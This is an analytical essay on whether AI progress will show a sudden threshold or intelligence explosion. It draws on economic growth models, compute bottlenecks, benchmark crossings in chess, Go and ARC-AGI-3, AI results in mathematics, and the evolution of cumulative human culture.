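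Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, laboratories can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms make the largest training runs more productive in the same proportion, so a laboratory that needs experiments near the frontier cannot run more of them. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. It adds that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen.

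That argument against a σ of 0 is good but not decisive. Training runs grew enormously over the same ten years, and Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements yield large gains only at large scale, so progress might have slowed with a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought also calculates how fast software could improve with today's chips and unlimited AI labour, if compute and labour start with equal weight. (It uses a different parameter, which the table converts to σ.)

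| σ between compute and labour | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Economists' estimates from other industries imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought considers anything below 10 implausible, because unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. It also notes that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they reflect the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. It guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers rather than measurement.

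If σ is 0.83, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress 6 times faster, compared with 10 times faster if σ is 1. A 100,000-fold increase makes it 20 times faster rather than 316 times faster. A bottleneck this strong would do little to prevent the early part of an acceleration but would severely limit the later part. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

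The compute bottleneck also makes a small speed-up hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory has automated 90 per cent of its research and works only twice as fast. Automating the remaining tasks will bring a jump if the people doing them are the constraint, but very little if chips are. An outsider who knows only the two figures can't tell which to expect. Someone inside the laboratory could at least check whether staff time or computing power is holding up experiments.

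### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines when AI labour can replace human labour, leaving experiments aside. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work a given stock of chips can do.

AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do can't make up for each other. A laboratory might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI becomes able to do every task but gets no more efficient, the laboratory is limited to the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. If AI becomes endlessly efficient but can do only half of the tasks, the people doing the other half limit research capacity to about six times what the 1,000 researchers could do alone. This assumes the paper's baseline of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If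 σ is 0, the limit is twice what the researchers could do alone, as in Amdahl's law.

In this model, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so there is no last task. Progress can still accelerate if the human share shrinks and efficiency grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. The speed of automation therefore matters more than its completion, and researchers can try to measure that speed now.

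The paper uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that AI completes with 50 per cent success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for 46 per cent of its growth in the estimate the paper uses. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The paper compares both the resulting growth in capability and the growth in efficiency with the growth of research staff. This gives two counterparts of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

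The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. If the tasks came in fixed proportions, the capability estimate would still be about 1.35. The capability and efficiency figures both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, which drew their inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The paper stresses that this share depends on the choice of ranges, so it isn't the probability of an explosion.

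Efficiency was the lower figure in 80 per cent of the simulations, and it is also harder to estimate. The paper combines estimates that range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year.

The estimate for capability may be too favourable, because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Some short tasks may be hard to automate, such as judging which idea deserves the next large experiment. The human share would then stop shrinking even as the time horizon kept growing.

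### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

The models so far hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI can help design better chips, and the income it earns can pay for more of them. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of takeoff, already centred on computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector raises productivity in the others, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop would do so alone. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

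*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same economists, puts the threshold for explosive growth well below full automation. If AI takes over an equal share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent is enough. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished less in hardware than elsewhere.

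Much of the difference between the 13 per cent and Charles Jones's "vast majority" comes from σ, which Davidson and colleagues assume is 1. Under that assumption, a millionfold increase in AI labour on 13 per cent of the tasks multiplies output about six times, and further increases keep raising it. If the tasks came in fixed proportions, the same automation could never raise output by more than 15 per cent, even if people moved freely to the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, and they show that automating further tasks fast enough can offset them. The 13 per cent is therefore better evidence of how far one assumption can move the threshold than of where the threshold lies.

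Unlike the model in which people are stuck, this one predicts a visible change in advance. The long-run growth rate of output has doubled by the time AI does 8 per cent of tasks. Feedback through hardware would take longer to show than feedback through software, because better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. As in Burtsev's model, feedback loops only slightly stronger than an explosion requires may take many decades to produce one.

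## Is human-level capability a special point on the progress curve?

Many people place the threshold at "human level" rather than at a particular share of research being automated. They may mean that AI improves at a different pace after that point, that it suddenly becomes much more useful, or that it can begin to replace the people who build it. Any of these can be true without the others. A chess program may improve at the same rate before and after it overtakes the world champion, even as it goes from losing almost every game against the champion to winning almost every one. We can't tell from its rate of improvement or its results whether it could help anyone write a better chess program.

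### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky, and later Bostrom, argued that human ability is not a special point in computation. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, because their brains have the same design and are nearly the same size. People tend to picture a scale with the village idiot at the bottom and Einstein at the top. Yudkowsky and Bostrom saw no reason to expect an improving AI to slow down between the two, or to stop at Einstein's level.

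This is an argument against a change of pace at human level, but it still predicts that the passage will look abrupt. Suppose the village idiot is at 98 on such a scale and Einstein at 100, and an AI gains 10 points a year. It needs nearly ten years to reach the village idiot and about ten weeks more to reach Einstein. (The positions are invented, since nobody has a scale of this kind.)

Drawing progress as a single curve also treats intelligence as one quantity, but machines have overtaken people at different abilities at different times. They were faster at arithmetic by the 1940s, and won at chess and Go many decades later. If this continues, AI will not reach human level on a single date, and a threshold at human level would have to mean the date when AI overtakes people at some particular ability, perhaps the last one.

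### How long did earlier crossings take?

If the human range is narrow, AI should cross it quickly. AI Impacts tested this by estimating how long machines took to improve from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. The table gives its figures for chess, Go and image recognition, with draughts added for comparison.

| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
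| Draughts | First complete games, about 1952 | World title, 1994 | About 42 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Victory over the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The chess figures, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), are the most informative because chess has a numerical scale. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest human rating as of 2020 was 2882. The best machine was rated about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* adds a rating of 1631 for the best program of 1984. Machines therefore gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, 58 a year from 1984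 to 2006, when they overtook people, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The pace changed more in the middle of the human range, around 1984, than at the top of it, around 2006.

Results against the champion changed much less evenly. A program rated 400 points below the champion should score 9 per cent against him, an equally rated one 50 per cent and one rated 400 points above him 91 per cent. Even if the program's rating rises at a constant rate, its score climbs fastest when it is level with the champion. Any test that compares AI with a person in this way will show its steepest change at that person's level, for reasons unrelated to how AI improves.

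The early data are poor. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another graph puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date for chess depends on the definition, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, nine years before any program was rated above the best human. Early Go programs seldom played in human tournaments and had no ratings, so the date they reached beginner level is an informed guess (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The image recognition figure (AI Impacts 2020) covers only the range from an untrained to a trained person, on an unusual test whose thousand categories include many breeds of dog.

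Practice is also the main problem with using these studies against Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A beginner at chess is usually an intelligent person who hasn't learned the game, so the gap between beginner and champion mostly reflects training. The studies show that the human range in a particular skill can be very wide, but the range in general ability might still be narrow, and there is no equivalent of the Elo scale to measure it.

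Another argument is that progress slows near human level. A system that learns by imitating people has no examples of anything better than the best of them, so it may stall once it has caught up. Go is the clearest counterexample. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke, a gap of about 360 Elo points. Chess programs took seven or eight years to gain that much after they passed the human record. But self-play worked because the rules of Go determine who has won, so a stall is still possible for skills that nobody can mark automatically.

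### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in nine months

A much faster crossing took place in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent.

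The table shows the results that followed. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that they still fit in the context window.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
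| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July score is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), the September scores are from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the December scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Part of the jump comes from the scoring. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it. The foundation divides this baseline by the AI's number of moves and squares the result. It also stops the AI after about five times the baseline. A model that halved its moves with each new version would score nothing at eight times the baseline, 6 per cent at four times, 25 per cent at twice and 100 per cent at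 parity, so the last halving would add three-quarters of the score.

The set-up accounts for another part. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score by preserving its reasoning and compressing its history. Zeng and colleagues built a "harness", software around a model that organises its work, for Sol. It made Sol write each game's rules as a program and test them against what it saw. On the public games, Sol scores 13 per cent without the harness and 95 per cent with it. Much of the ability that seemed to arrive in September was therefore already available in July to anyone who gave the model a way to remember and to test its guesses.

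This looks rather like the "last gear" of the generality threshold, a small addition that turns nearly useless parts into a working whole. But the effect has been narrow. The public games are easier than the private ones on which the foundation bases its official scores, and the foundation found that harnesses built for some games often failed on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because it scored this without OpenAI's adaptations. The adapted run didn't need more computing, since it cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

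A benchmark of this type gives little warning before a model crosses the threshold. Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, reported scores of 3 per cent at best on the previous version of the test and said that scores below 5 per cent were generally noise. A model can improve a great deal within that range without anyone noticing.

### When does AI become more useful?

The usual argument for a jump in usefulness is that an AI that does a whole job needs no human involvement. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report. An AI writes it in a minute, but someone then spends 20 minutes checking it, so the firm produces reports about three times as fast as the analyst did alone. Once the firm trusts the AI enough to stop checking, it produces them 60 times as fast as the analyst did, although the AI may be making only slightly fewer mistakes than it did a month earlier.

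The jump in this example is real, but it depends little on AI reaching human level. Firms can stop checking when the remaining mistakes cost less than the checks. That point may be well below a careful person's reliability for product descriptions and well above it for aircraft software. Different jobs would reach it in different years, so the economy as a whole might see a long series of small jumps.

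Human level matters more in work where people have already done everything they easily can. Suppose mathematical problems have difficulties from 0 to 100, with ten problems at each point, and mathematicians have solved everything up to 70. An AI that rises from 50 to 70 in two years solves no open problems. Over the next six months, at the same pace, it reaches 75 and solves fifty. Its ability improves at a steady rate throughout, but it produces new results only after passing human level, because people have already solved all the easier problems.

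### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that this shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean AI would do well in research, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

The first open problems that AI helped solve were mostly obscure. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, whose status is tracked on a public website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though in some cases only because someone rediscovered an old solution. According to *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026), AI tools had helped solve about 50 of Erdős's conjectures by late March 2026. Scientific American's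 *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described such early successes as minor.

Then the problems became harder and better known. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it AI's most significant result so far. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) dates to 1939. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

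djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years earlier, people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. By the time of the post, AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder knows of no precedent in the history of science. The post's closest comparison is to professional Go players after AlphaGo, but they can still compete with each other, whereas a theorem stays proved once anyone has proved it.

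Earlier trends showed the direction of progress, but not when AI would start solving famous problems. Fifteen months before the October release, AI was at the level of the best school pupils, and each following season brought results on harder problems. Shortly before famous problems began to be solved, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group, that Olympiad gold was a good baseline for what to expect from a leading model. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), wrote that he had thought of that result as "complete science fiction".

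Some of the abruptness comes from the choice of measure. A count of famous problems solved stays at zero while AI solves obscure ones, just as an ARC-AGI-3 score stays near zero while a model is merely slow. People who followed the Erdős problems saw AI's output rise months earlier than people who followed only the famous ones. AI also solved problems that few people had attempted before it solved those on which many had failed, which fits the idea of a backlog.

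Effort could be another explanation, because a company can buy more results by running more machines for longer. The October results weigh against this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said that almost all came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The zeta function result was an exception and probably took far more. Costs were similar in August, when OpenAI published ten results that had needed about $2,000 of computing altogether, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Counterexamples, where one might expect brute force to do best, made up only 21 per cent of the 372 October results.

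The number of attempts does matter, however. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it got somewhere with 372 of them, or 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues estimate that it completely solved 63 per cent of those 372, which is about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. If an earlier model would have succeeded on one problem in 200, a mathematician who tried it on ten would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail on all of them. With the new model, the same mathematician has a better than even chance of at least one success. Most people base their impressions on informal tests like this, so they would have gone from thinking "it can't do this" to "it can" while a large systematic test would have shown a rising percentage. If OpenAI or anyone else had given the same 4,000 problems to each model since 2025, the shape of the rise would be much clearer.

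The most likely explanation is that AI's ability rose quickly to the level of many problems just beyond human reach, and that attempts were cheap enough for one company to try thousands of them. It is uncertain whether the rate of improvement in ability also changed in mid-2026, because no common scale covers both Olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is therefore good evidence that output can jump when AI passes the best people in a field, but weak evidence that progress itself speeds up at that point.

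The output has so far been less useful outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, although he expected that people who understood all the new ideas would find some. Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check some of the results. About 42 per cent of them came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. In most other fields, a person would still have had to check them all.

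### Replacing the people who build AI

Human-level capability is not a special point in the growth equation, although the third claim is that AI that equals expert researchers closes the feedback loop. Depending on r, the loop may pass its critical point while people are still better at some of the work, or it may not pass that point even when AI equals them at everything.

Reaching human level may still greatly increase the amount of research labour, depending on what AI costs at that point. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers can afford to run only ten AI researchers of equal skill, its workforce grows by 1 per cent. If it can afford to run 100,000, its workforce grows about a hundredfold as soon as AI is good enough. Mathematics looks like the second case. By the time AI could solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, it was doing so for a few hundred dollars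 each. AI had become cheaper than human experts before it matched their ability, and replacement is abrupt when the changes happen in that order.

AI research differs from mathematics in ways that should weaken the effect. It depends on experiments, which need chips no matter how many researchers there are, and it has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether an idea is good. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and an exact check on their answers. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, fit that description, but choosing which approach to spend a year on does not.

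In mathematics, people had also written down the questions long before. According to Faisal, after this year's results the ARC Prize team draws a similar distinction between working through problems that someone has already formalised and creating new ideas. The team is building ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test for the creation of new ideas. A model might do very badly on that test and still take over most of the work in an AI laboratory, as long as the remaining researchers can supply questions fast enough.

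## What does human evolution show about a threshold for general ability?

The case for a generality threshold rests largely on a comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Only humans have built cities and travelled to the Moon, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and no extra module for engineering. It has some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main difference is that it is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains reached that size in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that at some point a little more of the same thing had enormous effects, and that this can probably happen with AI too.

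A three- or fourfold increase is small by the standards of AI. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or more than six triplings. They mention it to show how quickly AI can grow by the factor that separates human brains from chimpanzee brains in size. But AI has then already grown by that factor several times without a jump in ability as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans.

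Brain size can't fully explain human ability either, since an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 6,000. For most of that time, people lived as hunter-gatherers whose tools improved slowly. This long delay would be hard to understand if a large brain were enough, but it makes more sense if people also needed time to build up knowledge.

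### How culture can have a threshold

Many animals have culture in the sense that they learn habits from one another, but cumulative culture is rarer. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes it as a process in which changes build up over many generations, until people can do things that nobody could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect.

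A ratchet can have a critical point. Suppose that people invent new techniques mostly by improving or combining old ones, so that each generation adds 7 per cent to the stock. If each generation also forgets 10 per cent, the stock shrinks by 3 per cent, and less than a twentieth is left after a hundred generations. If people are slightly better at passing things on and forget only 5 per cent, the stock grows by 2 per cent a generation and is seven times as large after a hundred. Jan Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* similarly describes the beginning of human culture as the point at which ideas that spread from brain to brain passed a reproduction number of 1.

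The anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out a more detailed version, *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, N learners each have some level of skill at a craft such as making fishing nets. They all try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up worse than that person, because copying is hard, but now and then someone does better through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the new best person. Average skill, z, then changes in each generation by

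Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely the copies vary. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape Henrich assumes for the copying errors. His symbols have nothing to do with the growth equation for AI research, in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

The best of N learners is ahead of the average by β × ln N, so a larger population has a better person to copy. Wide variation also helps, because the next generation copies the lucky results and ignores the rest. Skill improves only if these gains exceed the loss in copying, which requires N above e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, the critical number is 616, and a single learner has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of doing better than the person they copy.

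The table shows how the critical number depends on the difficulty of the skill. The changes are in units of β.

| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep getting better at the two easier skills and gradually lose the hardest one.

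Skill changes slowly when a population is just above or below the critical number. With α/β at 7, a population of 600 loses 2.6 units of skill over a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, while a population of 650 gains 5.4. The difference would be too small to see in a single generation of net makers. Each skill has its own critical number, so a growing population would pass them one after another, and its overall toolkit might improve quite smoothly.

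The model doesn't produce an explosion either. If N stays the same, skill rises by the same amount in every generation. Acceleration requires an additional feedback loop, such as better tools feeding more people, who then make better tools. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models such a loop and finds that small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of techniques.

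Brain size and culture can also reinforce each other. When there is more knowledge worth learning, natural selection favours brains that can hold more of it, and larger brains allow more knowledge to accumulate. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled this in 2018 and found that it becomes a runaway process only under a narrow range of conditions. If this happened to our ancestors, their large brains were partly a result of culture, and brain size was not an independent cause that happened to pass a critical value.

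### Tasmania

Henrich designed his model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich estimates that the island had between 800 and 1,000 adult learners of any one craft, and he argues that this was too few to sustain the more difficult crafts.

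Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

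Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn the way the model assumes. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. Simulations in which learners copy only their parents, or do whatever most people do, show no link between population and skill. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by calculating that if people copy the best person some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. The dispute is therefore partly about how often people in small societies seek out an expert, and the ethnographic evidence on this varies between societies.

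Direct tests have mostly gone against Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found that larger populations had more complex culture. However, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the predicted effect among 40 groups of farmers and herders. The tests may also be measuring the wrong number. According to *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022), the number of learners that matters can be much smaller than the number of people, for example when many pupils learn from one teacher. The model might then still be right, but a census couldn't show how close a population is to the critical point.

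These are good reasons to doubt that population size is the control variable. They are much weaker evidence against a ratchet with a critical point, because the accuracy of copying could have changed instead. But anthropologists can't measure how accurately people copied one another half a million years ago.

### How sudden was the change?

Some archaeologists used to think that modern behaviour appeared abruptly, in a "human revolution" throughout the Old World between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, perhaps because people's brains had reorganised and they had acquired language. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that the change was gradual and began much earlier in Africa. They found the first signs of modern behaviour alongside the stone tools of 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Barbed bone points, which had seemed typical of the supposed revolution, appeared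 in Africa 89,000 years ago.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for an earlier and more specific change. They counted the steps needed to make each of 62 kinds of stone tool from 57 sites. They compared these with tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). These comparisons show how much complexity is possible without cumulative culture.

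| Period | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | Up to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | Up to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture probably began about 600,000 years ago. The date is imprecise because 62 examples spread over 3.3 million years average only one every 53,000 years. But other evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to attach stone points to wooden shafts. Attaching the points is very hard to learn just by watching, partly because it requires glue. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (2025) describes hand axes from Jaljulia, in Israel, whose makers removed flakes in a planned way. It interprets such tools as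 evidence of cumulative culture at about the same stage.

Recent work has also made the period before the change look longer and less eventful. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates that our ancestors began to make flaked stone tools about 3.9 million years ago, and suggests that even the earliest of them used tools at least as well as chimpanzees do. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of the oldest African tools and found no gap long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge. Our ancestors may therefore have handed down toolmaking for more than two million years before they built on it much. Individuals may also have kept reinventing such simple tools, in which case there was less to hand down.

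An archaeologist living 600,000 years ago, with the whole record up to that point, would have seen brains grow gradually and the most complex tools go from four steps to seven in 1.2 million years. Extending the tool trend, the archaeologist would have predicted eight or nine steps for today, about half of the later maximum, and would have had no reason to expect farming or rockets. To this extent, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a record of gradual change can precede an enormous change.

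But the same archaeologist would have had plenty of time to notice the mistake. At 25 years per generation, 24,000 generations have passed since then, more than 23,000 of them before farming. One commenter on Kulveit's essay thinks that our species was only a moderate improvement on other early humans when it appeared, and that farming is a better candidate for a sharp turn. People took up farming independently in six places, and all six populations are unlikely to have had the same mutation so late. The cause was more probably a change in the environment or something that had built up everywhere, such as knowledge or population.

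We also chose this example because we know how it ended. Brains have grown in many lineages, including elephants and dolphins, but no other species has developed technology like ours. An observer who predicted a takeoff whenever an animal's brain tripled in size would have raised many false alarms.

### Was natural selection looking for the same thing?

Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. In a passage quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano points out that chimpanzees did not evolve to do science or design technology, because these skills have little to do with what makes a chimpanzee successful. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them, but natural selection would not have favoured those changes. An individual gains little from passing knowledge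 to the next generation, even if the group eventually gains a great deal.

Progress was fast when selection for these skills finally became strong, but it may have been continuous from then on. AI companies, by contrast, always aim for usefulness. If a simple change would greatly improve a chimpanzee-level AI, Christiano expects companies to find it early, before many such changes accumulate.

Ngo replies that culture may not have been useful to our ancestors any earlier, because it may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. If each person copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, it passes through about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent, it passes through about 20. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. Ngo gives this explanation a 40 per cent chance of being the main one.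 He gives 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that culture would have been useful but selection on individuals did not favour it. He gives the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex to evolve before other skills were in place.

If Christiano's explanation is wrong, researchers who aim directly at usefulness could still see a jump, because one ability might be of little use until another is developed. Ngo adds that researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. An idea found late may have a larger effect than it would have had earlier, because researchers by then have much more computing power to apply to it.

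The two settings that tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 are a small example of such an oversight. But OpenAI described them about four months after the benchmark appeared, whereas natural selection can leave a useful ability undeveloped for millions of years. With thousands of people looking for ways to make AI more useful, a large and simple improvement is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. This supports Christiano, although it doesn't apply to improvements that nobody can make until something else has been developed.

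*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that evolution proceeds by small genetic steps, so if ability rose quickly, some small steps must have had large effects. The essay takes this as weak evidence that AI researchers will also find small changes with large effects, particularly since they train AI on stand-ins for intelligence rather than intelligence itself. A commenter answers that the rise may have been quick only compared with the earlier period, when selection for intelligence was weak. Both accounts fit the fossils and the tools, and we can't choose between them without knowing how strongly selection favoured intelligence at each stage, which nobody knows.

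### AI starts with human culture

Quintin Pope makes a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with, and people who expect one often cite human evolution as evidence. Pope thinks the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI development does not share.

Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, compared with one step of genetic evolution. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genes can change. Once our ancestors could pass on a reasonable amount of what they knew, they could use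 a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost.

Developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They do train most new models from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, reusing all the work from earlier models would save only about 11 per cent of the newest model's computing power. AI also learns from text that people have accumulated over centuries, so it has benefited from culture from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, saying that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI has had some knowledge of both from the start.

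Kulveit thinks Pope is wrong about animals, which pass on what they have learned in many ways, such as teaching their young or leaving them a dam to live in. About 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which should make imitation easy. If animals could already learn from their parents, the lack of a way to pass on learning can't explain why culture took so long to accumulate. Early stone tools changed little for a long time, which fits this objection if people really were copying one another.

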